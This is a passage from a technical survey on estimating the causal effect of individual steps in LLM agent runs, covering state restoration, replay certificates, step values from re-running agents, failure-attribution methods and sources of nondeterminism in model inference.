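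A protocol's resource limits can change a step's effect. On one of these tasks, some models begin by installing a large set of statistical packages. This works when there is plenty of memory, but otherwise it can crash the machine before the agent has written any code. An agent that writes the mathematics from scratch avoids this problem. Similarly, a replay that gives the agent a fresh budget of 50 steps, when the original run had only ten left, would distort the measured effect of a mistake.

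The grader is also part of the protocol. Shah prefers fixed rules to a language model's judgement, which adds its own noise. Pakhomov and Nijkamp have planned, but not run, an experiment in which a language model would help construct the edited histories but would not score any outcomes.

Finally, the two arms must not affect each other. *Spreadsheet-RL* (2026), which trains agents on spreadsheet tasks, gives every run its own folder because runs that share a workbook can overwrite each other's edits or corrupt the file that the grader checks. *AMBER* (2026) gives each simultaneous run its own copy of a website when the task can change the site's data.

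When arms run one after the other, the first can also affect the second. In ADK, Google's toolkit for building agents, rewinding a session restores that session's data but not the data stored for the user or the whole application, according to its documentation. Suppose the first arm saves the note "this customer has already received a refund" in the user's record. After the rewind, the second arm starts with that note even though no refund took place in its own history.

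### Why restoring the state is enough

These assumptions play the same role as the econometric condition introduced earlier, that the shock $X_t$ is independent of $U$, everything else that affects the outcome. Rambachan and Shephard (2020), in *Econometric analysis of potential outcomes time series*, state a version of this condition in terms of potential outcomes, the outcomes that would follow each possible action. Given the past, the action that occurs must be unrelated to these potential outcomes. Without such an assumption, they note, an impulse response is only the difference between two conditional averages. It shows which outcomes tend to follow an action, which may have little to do with what the action causes.

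In a replay, the researcher fixes the state before assigning an action to each copy, so the assignment can't depend on how hard the task is or anything else in $U$. Leakage between the arms would break this independence, because one arm's action would be part of the other arm's $U$.

Zhang's restored-state result is that the average difference between paired outcomes is an unbiased estimate of $\Delta(q;\rho)$ if the researcher restores the same effective state before both actions, both actions are possible and well defined in that state, and both arms follow the same protocol $\rho$.

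The reason is short. Let $m(z,a)$ be the expected outcome when action $a$ occurs in state $z$ and the run then continues under $\rho$. The first arm's outcome is $m(z,a)$ on average. The second arm's is the average of $m(z,a')$ over alternatives drawn from $q$. The expected difference is therefore

$$m(z,a)-E_{a'\sim q}\big[m(z,a')\big],$$

and averaging over the states and actions that the researcher samples gives $\Delta(q;\rho)$. The same $z$ appears in both terms. Whatever led the agent to its original action, such as a misleading search result or a difficult customer, is present in both arms and can't explain a difference between them.

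This argument doesn't assume that the agent is linear, and the researcher doesn't have to know everything that $z$ contains, as long as the copy includes it all. The two arms can use the same random draws or separate ones. As long as each arm on its own still follows $\rho$, this choice affects only the precision of the estimate, because the expected value of a difference is the difference of the expected values either way.

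Two states are effectively the same if they agree in everything that could affect the rest of the run. A researcher can rarely confirm this by looking at the saved data.

### Two worlds with the same log

Zhang also shows what can go wrong without a restored state. Let $Z$ be the result of a fair coin toss that the log doesn't record. The logged history is always the same, the agent's action $A$ equals $Z$, and the outcome is always 1. A researcher with only the log sees two actions, each taken half the time and always successful, and might naturally conclude that the choice makes no difference.

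To see why this doesn't follow, suppose a support agent looks up each customer in either a new database ($A=1$) or an old one ($A=0$). Half of the accounts have moved to the new database, and a flag on the agent's screen shows whether the customer's account is one of them. The agent follows the flag and always finds the account, but the logging software doesn't save the flag. The log is consistent with both of the following worlds.

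| World | Account | Outcome with new database | Outcome with old database | Effect of choosing the new one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new database holds every account, the old one only those that have not moved | Moved ($Z=1$) | 1 (logged) | 0 | +1 |
| | Not moved ($Z=0$) | 1 | 1 (logged) | 0 |
| The old database still holds every account, the new one only those that have moved | Moved ($Z=1$) | 1 (logged) | 1 | 0 |
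| | Not moved ($Z=0$) | 0 | 1 (logged) | −1 |

The average effect of choosing the new database is $\tfrac12(1)+\tfrac12(0)=+\tfrac12$ in the first world and $\tfrac12(0)+\tfrac12(-1)=-\tfrac12$ in the second. The worlds differ only in outcomes that never occurred, so their logs are identical no matter how many runs are collected. If each account were in only one of the databases, the two effects would be +1 and −1, and the average really would be zero.

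A researcher can tell these worlds apart with a replay, by restoring a run in which the account has moved and making the agent search the old database. The search fails in the first world and succeeds in the second. The replay works only if the restored copy includes the account's true status. If the restoration software resets every account to "not moved", the replay gives an effect of 0 in the first world and −1 in the second, whichever account the original run dealt with.

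The counterexample depends on the agent having seen something that the log omitted. If the log held everything the model received, only the sampler's random numbers could make the agent act differently on two identical histories, and those numbers don't depend on which accounts have moved. But an agent's transcript often leaves out a screen image, a memory file or a setting in the surrounding software.

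### Total and direct effects

A step can affect a run by changing the world, for example by deleting a file, and by changing the history that the agent reads afterwards. The total effect includes both changes and every later decision that follows from them. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller's response is a total effect because their definition lets the shock work through any later channel. Rambachan and Shephard also let later actions differ between the two paths, whereas an earlier version of their framework held them equal. Shah's software also measures a total effect when it resamples a step and lets the agent continue.

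Editing only the history measures the effect of what the agent is shown while the environment stays as it is, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp call a controlled direct effect. This is different from the effect of the step itself. Suppose a coding agent deletes a configuration file at step 10. At step 20 a researcher removes every mention of the deletion from the history and lets the agent continue, but doesn't restore the file. If the agent fails again, this doesn't show that the deletion was harmless, because the missing file may have caused the failure.

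Invented success rates for the four possible combinations show how far apart the two effects can be.

| | File missing | File restored |
|---|---|---|
| History shows the deletion | 20% | 70% |
| History edited to omit it | 10% | 80% |

The total effect of the deletion is the difference between the top-left and bottom-right cells, a loss of 60 percentage points. Editing only the history gives a comparison between the two left cells. There, the agent does 10 points better with the original history, because it reads about its mistake and knows which file to restore. A researcher who mistook this difference for the effect of the deletion would get the sign wrong. With the file restored, the same edit has the opposite effect, so a direct effect also depends on the environment state the researcher holds fixed.

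The combination in the lower left cell is also unlikely to arise in a real run. The agent reads a history in which nothing went wrong, then finds a file missing without explanation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore propose measuring the total effect by either forking the run before the mistake or changing the history and the environment together.

Direct effects are worth measuring on their own when the question is how an agent responds to what it reads. One experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite kept the wording of a wrong claim the same and changed only its apparent source. This edit changed nothing in the outside world, so its whole effect was direct. Models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from a user, a tool or a memory than when it appeared in their own reasoning.

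Coding agents can do a lot of damage to their environment. In an experiment called ChainSWE, agents fixed a series of bugs in one piece of software. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each stage started from code with correct versions of the earlier fixes, and 36.5% when they had to build on the code they had left behind. An analysis that edited only the agents' histories would leave the inherited code in place and could miss much of this loss.

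### A snapshot that seemed complete

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested how easily a restored state can differ from the original. They wrote software to save and restore states in AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark of tool-use tasks whose tools can fail at random. They chose 24 states, covering six subject areas, two task sizes and two points in the run. A fixed script that knew the right answers completed the task from each state, without a language model.

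They compared saved states by their hashes, short codes that are computed from the data and change if the data change. When they deliberately altered one field in a saved state, the check detected the change in all 45 cases. But a hash covers only what the snapshot contains, so the check can't detect differences in anything the snapshot leaves out.

In the main test, they restored five copies of each state in processes that started from the same random seed, the number from which a program generates its sequence of random numbers. The five copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

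The snapshot had left out the program's position in the random sequence. Suppose the sequence begins 0.62, 0.03, 0.71, 0.44, and a tool fails whenever its number is below 0.05. The live run used the first two numbers before the snapshot, so its next two calls get 0.71 and 0.44 and succeed. A restored copy starts the sequence again, so its first call gets 0.62 and succeeds, but its second gets 0.03 and fails. All five copies do the same, so comparing them with one another revealed nothing.

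When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored the position in the sequence, the differences from the live run disappeared in all 24 states at both failure rates. Rebuilding a state by replaying the recorded steps from the beginning with the same seed worked equally well.

If the live run and the copies had used unrelated random numbers, they would have differed in an estimated 45% of states at the lower failure rate and 84% at the higher. The observed shares were 38% and 83%, so using a restored copy was roughly equivalent to drawing the tools' random outcomes afresh. Fresh draws are suitable for estimating an average over many continuations, but they can't show how this particular run would have gone with the same random outcomes. The five copies also share a seed and a script, so they amount to one continuation repeated five times.

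None of these differences changed a final grade, because the script could try up to ten times for each piece of information it needed. At a failure rate of 20%, the chance of ten failures in a row is about one in ten million. Someone who checked only the grades would have concluded that the replay was perfect. The experiment shows that a snapshot with a matching hash can be incomplete, but it didn't test whether or how often this would change an agent's behaviour. A language model might react to a failed call by trying a different plan, which could make an early difference grow.

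### The replay certificate

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that researchers publish a replay certificate with any claim that something in an agent's history caused its behaviour. The certificate is the measured rate at which restored continuations agree with a separate reference run when neither has been edited. The reference can be the live run or a state rebuilt from the recorded steps. The researcher sets the required rate of agreement in advance.

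How closely the restored and live continuations must match depends on the claim. A claim about one particular path requires exact replay, in which a fixed script and the same random draws produce identical continuations. For a claim about average outcomes, individual continuations may differ, but a named measure, such as the success rate, must match within a stated margin. This weaker check is usually the relevant one because most step effects are averages. The researcher should also show that the check would have caught a real difference.

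Several existing methods replay agents from an intermediate point, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp found none that reported such a measurement. Shah's software comes close because it provides for an action-match rate (the share of replayed steps at which the agent repeats its recorded action), but Shah's paper gives no figure for it.

Many agents run on hosted models, whose output can vary even at temperature zero because of small numerical differences inside the model, so exact replay may be impossible. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with identical seeds to a model hosted by another company, and none of four repeated calls reproduced the original response, whereas all 34 calls did on a system they controlled. The hosted sample is tiny, and the provider may have discarded the seed.

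This objection rules out exact replay on such services, but not the weaker certificate. The weaker certificate requires a lot of data, because showing that two success rates are nearly equal takes far more data than showing that they differ. For their planned experiment, Pakhomov and Nijkamp estimate that showing equality within five percentage points would take the equivalent of about 1,500 independent pairs of runs, roughly three times what the design provides. A live run also supplies only one continuation from each state, so the comparison has to pool many states, and errors in opposite directions could then cancel out.

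A certificate covers only what its test uses. If the test script never opens the browser, it can't detect that the restored browser has lost its login. Perfect agreement in the repaired AgentCE-Bench test therefore doesn't prove that the snapshot was complete, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp say. Such agreement is still much better evidence than a matching hash, and it is easy to collect for software that a researcher controls.

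### Actions that cannot be undone

Restoring a snapshot cannot reverse effects outside the system it covers, such as the refund that has already gone out. A second continuation may repeat those effects, for example by sending a customer the same email again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any way to roll back an agent's actions.

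Even when you can compensate for an action, for example by charging a refunded customer again, doing so doesn't restore the earlier state. The account now shows two transactions, and the customer may be annoyed. An arm that starts there measures the next step's effect from this changed state rather than the original one.

Live websites are a problem even when the agent only reads them, because prices, articles and search results change between one arm and the next. *WebHarbor* (2026) tested two benchmarks that use real sites. Bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in one, and changes to the sites had made 22% of the tasks in the other out of date. The paper therefore introduces working copies of 153 websites that a researcher can reset to a fixed starting point. These copies support tasks that involve logging in, booking and buying.

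A resettable copy of a site satisfies the assumption about the starting state, but the experiment then measures the step's effect in the copy. *WebHarbor* rebuilds the parts of each site that its tasks require and adds plausible wrong choices around them. Replay experiments are especially likely to reach pages missing from the copy, because they deliberately send agents off the usual path. If an unusual but sensible step leads to a missing page, the agent fails in the copy when it might have succeeded on the real site, and the step looks worse than it is.

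For messages and payments, researchers usually use a simulated tool that accepts the action and returns a plausible reply. The experiment can then show whether the agent sends a refund, but not how a real customer would respond to it. To learn that, a researcher would have to assign the step at random across many live conversations, with each customer receiving only one version. Random assignment makes the action independent of everything else about the customers, so the difference in average outcomes is a causal effect even though the researcher never restores a conversation to an earlier state. This difference measures the step's average effect across those customers, but not its effect on any one conversation.

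## How is a step's effect computed by re-running the agent?

Once a researcher can restore a run to any point, finding a step's effect takes only averages and a subtraction. The agent continues many times from just before the step and many times from just after it, and the effect is the difference between the two average outcomes. If $h_t$ is the history just before step $t$, with the environment in the matching state, then

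$$V_t=E[Y\mid h_t],\qquad \delta_t=V_{t+1}-V_t.$$

$V_t$ is the step value just before step $t$, $V_{t+1}$ is the value just after it, and $\delta_t$ is the step effect. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a Microsoft language model, applies the same difference to single tokens, the word fragments a model writes one at a time. Microsoft used it to find tokens that sharply changed the model's chance of answering correctly.

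### The algorithm

Starting from one recorded run of $T$ steps, the researcher does the following:

1. Save the agent's history and the state of its environment before every step.
2. For each step $t$ from 1 to $T$, restore the state just before that step and check that it matches the original.
3. Let the agent continue from there to the end $K$ times, with fresh random draws and the same step limit that the original run had left.
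4. Grade every continuation. The average grade is the estimate $\hat V_t$.
5. Use the recorded outcome as $\hat V_{T+1}$, since nothing remains to be drawn after the last step, and subtract neighbouring values to get $\hat\delta_t=\hat V_{t+1}-\hat V_t$.
6. Attach an interval to every value and every difference.

Continuations from just after step 2 are also continuations from just before step 3, so $T$ sets are enough for all $T$ effects. The effects add up to the recorded outcome minus $V_1$, the agent's average outcome on the task, because the intermediate values cancel. But because neighboring steps share an estimate, if $\hat V_3$ is too high, step 2's effect will be too large and step 3's too small.

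Shah uses two standard methods for the last item on the list. The Wilson interval is a range for a proportion that stays between 0 and 1 and works reasonably well in small samples. The bootstrap draws a new sample with replacement from the observed outcomes, keeping the sample size the same, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results.

*SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents recover from errors, compares recorded tool outputs, database values and state hashes with the restored ones before the agent may act. A simulated user then responds to the new continuation. The software never reuses the recorded replies because they might not fit what the agent now does. For example, a recorded customer might thank the agent for a refund it has just refused. Sometimes the model's server rejects the restored history, so the continuation has no outcome. The benchmark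 counts these cases as failures to recover and also reports them separately, which is sensible because silently dropping them could change the average.

All $K$ continuations have to start from the same history. Some training methods for agents instead compare this run's fifth step with the fifth steps of other runs of the same task, which takes less compute. *Back to the Definition* (2026) explains that this comparison is biased because the other runs usually reached their fifth step through different histories, so their average isn't the value of this run's history. Drawing extra samples from the same history removes the bias.

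Re-running the agent from every step takes a lot of computation. The amount grows with the square of the run's length, because a longer run has more points to restore and more steps left after each of them. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) derives a formula for tokens. Applied to an agent's run of $T$ steps, with $K$ continuations per point, it gives about $KT^2/2$ steps if the continued runs end up about as long as the original. With 60 steps and 32 continuations per point, that is roughly 58,000 steps, as many as in 960 complete runs.

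A search can reduce the number of re-runs. The Phi-4 method measures the change in the chance of success across a stretch of text and splits the stretch in two only if the change is large. If a harmful step and a recovery fall within the same stretch, their effects can cancel out, and the search then misses both.

### The refund run in numbers

Suppose the refund agent takes the same four steps as before and, at step 2, wrongly decides to refund with probability 0.3. A wrong decision leads to a bad outcome with probability 0.9 rather than 1, because the agent sometimes reconsiders before it pays. A right decision leads to a bad outcome with probability 0.1. A bad outcome counts as 1 and a good outcome as 0, so a step value is the probability of a bad outcome and a positive effect is harmful.

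Before the decision, the chance of a bad end is

$$0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.1=0.34.$$

The look-up always returns the same order, so the chance is also 0.34 before step 1. In the recorded run, the agent made the wrong decision and paid. The last column shows the approximate width the intervals would have if the researcher drew 100 continuations from each point and the proportions exactly matched the true chances.

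| Step | Chance of a bad end just before | Just after | Step effect | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0 | −0.13 to 0.13 |
| 2. Decide to refund | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| 3. Issue the refund | 0.90 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.16 |
| 4. Confirm | 1 | 1 | 0 | none, since no continuation ends well |

The effects sum to 0.66 because the probability of a loss rises from 0.34 at the start to 1 at the end. Issuing the refund still has a small effect because, until then, the agent had a one-in-ten chance of stopping.

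The method also works on successful runs. If the agent had decided to refund but reconsidered at step 3, the effects would have been 0, 0.56, −0.90 and 0, which sum to −0.34. The wrong decision at step 2 would have done just as much harm, but step 3 would have more than made up for it.

A right decision at step 2 would have lowered the chance of a bad end from 0.34 to 0.10, an effect of −0.24. Averaged over both decisions, the effect is $0.3\times0.56-0.7\times0.24=0$. The average is zero for any step as long as the continuations follow the same rules as the original run, because the value before a step is the average of the values that could come after it. You therefore can't predict a step's effect from the history, just as you can't predict a shock.

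A step includes the tool's result, so its effect can partly reflect bad luck with the tool. If the refund tool had failed at random, part of the change at step 3 would come from the failure, not the agent's choice. Restoring the run to the point between the action and the result would separate the two. When tools always respond the same way, the step effect is called the action's advantage in reinforcement learning, meaning how much better the action is than the agent's average behaviour at that point.

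### A response curve from the same continuations

So far each step has a single number, its effect on the final outcome. To get an impulse response, the researcher grades some intermediate quantity $W$ after every step of every continuation and compares the averages at each horizon $h$:

$$\delta_t(h)=E[W_{t+h}\mid h_{t+1}]-E[W_{t+h}\mid h_t].$$

This needs more grading but no more runs. Continuations must be compared at the same step number, so those that start before step $t$ must first take that step again.

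In the refund run, let $W$ be 1 if the refund has gone out and 0 if it hasn't. The response to the wrong decision is 0 at horizon 0, since no money has moved yet. It is 0.56 at horizon 1, when the agent pays or doesn't, and still 0.56 at horizon 2. If the company added a fifth step that cancelled half of all refunds at random, the response would fall to 0.28 at horizon 3. $W$ keeps its value if a continuation ends early, because the money stays paid or unpaid, whereas the number of errors in the current step has no obvious value after the run is over.

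Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured a curve of this kind in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, though they don't call it an impulse response. Their shock is compression, which replaces much of an agent's history with a summary once the history grows too long. At 590 compressions in AppWorld, they restored the same state and let the agent continue for up to five actions with either the fuller history or the new summary, repeating each version three to five times. With the summary, the agent took on average 0.108 more blocked actions (ones that returned an error) at the first action, and the effect stayed positive through the fifth. Repeats of earlier tool calls rose by only 0.031 at the first action, then by more from the second onward. Min and colleagues interpret this as the agent first running into errors because it has lost track of its position, then doing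 extra work to recover it.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-ran the released analysis and report a running total of 0.131 extra blocked or repeated actions after one action and 0.509 after five. The four later actions therefore added about 0.09 each on average, so the disturbance had faded only a little by the time the measurement stopped. They also point out that the experiment rebuilt each state by repeating the recorded actions but didn't measure whether the result matched the original. Both arms were rebuilt the same way, so a mismatch would make the curve describe slightly different states but wouldn't obviously favour either arm.

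### Why an irrelevant early step can seem decisive

Comparing the recorded run directly with resampled versions of it, without using step values, can credit a step with an effect it doesn't have. The recorded refund run has an outcome of 1. If the researcher redraws the decision and lets the agent carry on, the average outcome is 0.34, an apparent effect of 0.66. Redrawing the look-up gives the same average and the same apparent effect, although the look-up has no effect.

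When the agent continues from step 1, it has to make the decision again. It decides correctly in 70% of the new continuations, and the improvement is counted as an effect of the look-up. The apparent effects of steps 3 and 4 are 0.10 and 0. The apparent effects of all four steps add up to 1.42, more than the entire loss.

Keeping the later steps as they were can give the wrong estimate of a step's effect. Suppose the researcher changes the decision to "ask a supervisor" but leaves the recorded payment call in place. The payment still goes through, so the decision appears to have had no effect. *When Failures Propagate* (2026), a study of agents that search for information in several rounds, found that an agent can sometimes make up for a corrupted round with a later search. An experiment with fixed later rounds cannot show this recovery.

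Another idea is to redraw the later steps with the same random numbers, so that the same draw produces the same decision after either look-up. Shah leaves this as a possible refinement because it is hard to do once the two continuations have different text in their histories.

The problem disappears when the researcher subtracts neighbouring step values. The recorded outcome minus the average after redrawing step $k$ is $V_{T+1}-V_k$, which equals

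$$\delta_k+\delta_{k+1}+\dots+\delta_T.$$

Each misleading figure is the combined effect of step $k$ and everything after it. Subtracting the next step's figure therefore gives the effect of step $k$ alone: $0.66-0.66=0$ for the look-up, $0.66-0.10=0.56$ for the decision, and $0.10-0=0.10$ for the payment. This requires no further continuations.

Compression raises the same difficulty when a long run contains several summaries. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the agent's continuations with and without one summary, switching off all later compression in both arms. Otherwise an early summary could be blamed for harm caused by a later one. The paper proves that these effects, summed over a run and averaged over many runs, equal the total difference in success between an agent with compression and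 one without. This holds because ordinary steps have an average effect of zero, as described above, so only the summaries can change the expected outcome.

Of 197 compressions, each tested with nine continuations per arm, 151 lengthened the rest of the run, but only 12 of those did so by more than five steps. Eleven of the 197 lowered the chance of success by more than 0.5. Of the 67 compressions in failed runs, 43 left the chance of success unchanged, so most of them did not contribute to the failure.

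### Shah's point of commitment

Resampling an early step also resamples the later ones, so Shah uses a different rule to select a step. For every step, the software subtracts the average resampled outcome from the recorded outcome and computes a bootstrap interval for the difference. It then selects the latest step whose interval excludes zero. Shah calls this the point of commitment, the last point at which deciding again could still have made the run succeed.

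In the refund run, the rule correctly skips the look-up because the decision comes later and also has a clear effect. The rule then selects either the decision or the payment, depending on the number of continuations.

Suppose the researcher runs 20 continuations from just before step 3, and 18 end badly. The estimated effect is 0.10. A bootstrap sample of 20 outcomes includes neither good ending with probability $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, and the estimate from such a sample is zero. Because this happens more than 2.5% of the time, the 95% interval includes zero (it runs from 0 to 0.25), and the rule selects step 2. If 90 of 100 continuations end badly, the estimate is still 0.10, but a bootstrap sample almost always includes at least one good ending. The interval then runs from 0.05 to 0.16, so the rule selects step 3.

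The agent is the same in both cases, and the decision contributed more than five times as much to the loss as the payment did. Collecting even more data doesn't make the rule select step 2 again. With 1,000 continuations, it could select a step from which only ten runs ended well, even though that step would account for just 0.01 of the loss.

The choice of interval can also change which step is identified. For 18 bad ends in 20, the Wilson interval for the chance of a bad end is 0.70 to 0.97. This excludes 1, so the same 20 continuations would point to step 3. That is arguably the better result, because even one good end proves that the loss was not yet certain.

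So the rule can find the last chance to stop a failure, which is useful for deciding where to require human approval, but it doesn't reliably identify the step that did the most harm. The step effects avoid this problem because more continuations only make them more precise. The decision's effect stays near 0.56 and the payment's near 0.10.

Shah tested the rule only on an artificial model with three steps, in which the middle step decides the outcome. Resampling the last step had no significant effect, so the test could not reveal the rule's sensitivity to a small effect from a later step. Shah's separate method, which uses Shapley values to divide an outcome among steps, was tested on a second artificial model, in which a failure occurs only when two steps go wrong together. The refund case had no known right answer to test against.

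### Step values in real coding agents

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough application of the algorithm to real agents. An agent built on a Qwen model attempted 150 real software issues eight times each, and the researchers measured step values along 47 of its failed runs. Here a step value is the chance of success, so harmful steps lower it.

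To restore a run, they started a fresh container (an isolated copy of the software environment) and repeated the recorded commands. After each command, they compared the output and the changed files with the originals, and they discarded the run at the first mismatch. About three quarters of the runs they tried passed this check. They chose failed runs only from tasks that the agent solved in two to six of its eight attempts, which left 21 of the 150. This restriction makes sense because no step can lower the chance of success on a task that the agent always fails. However, it means the results don't describe failures on very easy or very hard tasks.

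The procedure first drew eight continuations at every fifth step (every tenth after step 50), then searched within the stretches where the success rate fell by at least 0.25. Once it had narrowed the largest drop to a single step, it raised the number of continuations on each side of that step to 32. A curve took 331 continuations on average, including about 55 used only to test other methods.

In a run on the plotting library Matplotlib, the agent did an ordinary code search at step 6 and turned to the wrong class, well before any error message appeared. The success rate fell from 9 of 32 continuations before that step to zero after it. In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest drop in success rate came at or before the agent's first edit to the code.

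But in 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell over several steps, and no single step accounted for even half of the loss. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on the measured curves, it identified the exact step with the largest drop in only 28% of trials. They consider the point of no return more reliable. This is the earliest step from which they can be confident that the chance of success stays below 15%, and they found one in every run.

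Some of the measured loss comes from the step limit. A continuation from step 80 of a run limited to 100 has only 20 steps left, and 31% of all continuations ran out of steps. When Shen and colleagues repeated the first screening of ten runs and gave each continuation the full limit, the largest drop stayed within three steps of its earlier position in six runs and moved later in the other four. Both versions are valid, but a step that wastes time looks more harmful when continuations get only the remaining steps. They also smoothed each curve so that it could never rise, which hides recoveries, though they saw clear recoveries in only two curves.

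Unlike Shah, they checked the values against new runs of a real agent. For 30 of the failures, they picked the earliest step at which starting over with only the remaining steps was predicted to succeed at least 10 percentage points more often than continuing. They then restarted the agent eight times for each failure, and it succeeded in 39% of these runs, compared with 26% for continuing. The curves had predicted 45%, which is a little too high, as expected when selecting the points where starting over looked best.

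### A possible repair and a harmful step

*CausalFlow*, which counts a step as responsible if any correction of it turns failure into success, tries three small corrections of every step except the last. The step's score is

$$\text{CRS}(s_i)=\max_{k=1,2,3}\;\mathbb 1[\text{correction } k \text{ of step } i \text{ leads to success}].$$

If several corrections work, the software keeps the one that changes the least text.

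By this method, *CausalFlow* repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. The rate was 52.4% on school mathematics problems, 44.5% on medical questions that require browsing, 41.2% on short programming tasks and 21.9% on difficult web searches. (The programming figures contain a slip, since the reported passes and failures add up to more than the number of tasks.)

Most of these repairs (354 of 555) are predictions. The software ran the corrected code on the programming tasks, but on the other three benchmarks a language model judged whether the corrected run would have succeeded. In a manual check of 30 repairs from each of the two browsing benchmarks, the judge was right in 86% to 91% of the cases clear enough to score. The prompt for writing corrections also contained the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Without that answer, the share of successful corrections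 fell by 21 percentage points on web searches and 6 on medical questions, but rose by 6 on programming and hardly changed on mathematics. The programming result is the most convincing because it doesn't rely on predicted outcomes or help from the answer.

Even a perfectly executed repair does not measure a step's effect. The table below applies three measures to the refund run. It assumes the correction to step 1 is another harmless look-up, the correction to step 2 is the right decision, and the correction to step 3 is a firm refusal to pay. The last column uses the placebo comparison by Canale and Soulis.

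| Step | Step effect | Chance that at least one of three corrections succeeds | Gain over the placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order | 0 | 96% | 0 |
| 2. Decide to refund | 0.56 | 99.9% | 0.80 |
| 3. Issue the refund | 0.10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 4. Confirm | 0 | 0% | 0 |

*CausalFlow*'s rule almost always gives the look-up a score of 1, because the agent then decides again and has three chances to get it right ($1-0.34^3=0.96$). The placebo removes this error, since putting the original look-up back works equally well. But the largest gain over the placebo comes from step 3, where a refusal is sure to save the money, although the trouble began at step 2. Canale and Soulis note that their own score likewise credits a step where one change can still lead to success, even though the failure may have started elsewhere. For five of their failures, no model they tested could repair the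 run with a single action, and they note that some failures combine several independent mistakes.

A repair can also reveal a mistake that the step effect doesn't show. If the agent always decided to refund in this situation, resampling its decision would give a step effect of zero, but replacing the decision would still lower the chance of a bad end from 0.9 to 0.1. This would probably be the most important step in the run for a developer who wants to fix the agent.

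## How much of the measured effect is random variation?

Two sets of continuations from the same point rarely give exactly the same success rate, so even a step that does nothing will usually seem to have a small effect. The size of this apparent effect depends on where randomness enters the run and how many continuations the researcher draws.

### Three sources of randomness

The model's sampler picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. The environment adds randomness when a tool fails, a web page changes or a simulated user replies differently. The software that serves the model can also compute slightly different probabilities from the same text.

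Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* why these sources need different remedies. A seed reproduces the sampler's draws if the model, the text and the numerical calculations stay the same. But it can't keep a database row unchanged or prevent a timeout. Controlling those requires a snapshot or recorded tool outputs. A seed usually can't remove numerical differences on a hosted service either.

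Small differences can grow because an agent builds on its own earlier text. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on 500 software issues ten times under each of twelve fixed settings, for a total of 60,000 runs. Success rates for the best and worst of the ten attempts at the benchmark differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the setting. On one issue, in the web framework Django, two runs at temperature zero matched for 93 tokens. Then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first searched a single file and later put its new code in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the issue. The example shows how early runs can diverge, but one pair can't prove that the wording decided the outcome, since the two kept diverging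 afterwards.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the random variation. For DeepSWE-preview, one of the models, it moved the median position of the first differing token from 5 to 56, which is still very early in a run, and it didn't reduce the spread between identical runs. It also lowered the success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%, so a researcher who sets the temperature to zero to get cleaner measurements may be measuring a different and worse agent.

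### Rounding and batch size

The numerical differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1000 + 4 is 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1008, which rounds to 1010. Real hardware keeps more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last few.

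A language model computes its scores by adding many numbers, and the order of addition depends on how many users' requests the server is processing together in a batch. When the batch is small, it is often fastest to split each sum among several processor cores and combine the partial sums, while in a large batch each core can do whole sums on its own. Because the order affects rounding, the same request can get slightly different scores depending on how many other people are using the service.

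Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that when the same input gives different outputs, the main cause is a change in the batch of requests processed together. A common explanation is that parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order, but repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gives identical results if the batch stays the same.

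According to *LLM-42* (2026), these tiny differences spread through the model's layers and into later tokens. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that they become visible when the two leading candidates for the next token have nearly equal scores, because a change in the last digit can then reverse their order. Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. The texts were all identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

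Batch-invariant kernels fix this. These low-level routines add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and with them all 1,000 texts were identical. They are slower, though. In a separate test, the same workload took 42 seconds with them and 26 without.

Noise from rounding matters much more when a method relies on getting the same text twice than when a researcher averages over fresh draws at the agent's normal temperature, because those continuations would differ anyway.

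### How many continuations an effect needs

If each arm has $K$ independent continuations and the success rates are $p_1$ and $p_0$, the standard error of their difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_0(1-p_0)}{K}}.$$

With 16 continuations per arm and success rates near one half, the standard error of the difference in success rates is $\sqrt{0.5/16}\approx0.18$. A 95% interval extends about 35 percentage points to either side of the estimate, so 16 continuations per arm are enough to detect only very large effects.

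To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $d$ at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher needs about

$$K=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_0(1-p_0)\,]}{d^2}$$

continuations per arm. For a 10-point difference near one half, that is about 390. Neighbouring steps share a set of continuations, so a run of 50 steps needs about 50 sets, or roughly 20,000 continuations. Even then, if no step had any effect, a 5% test would flag two or three of the 50.

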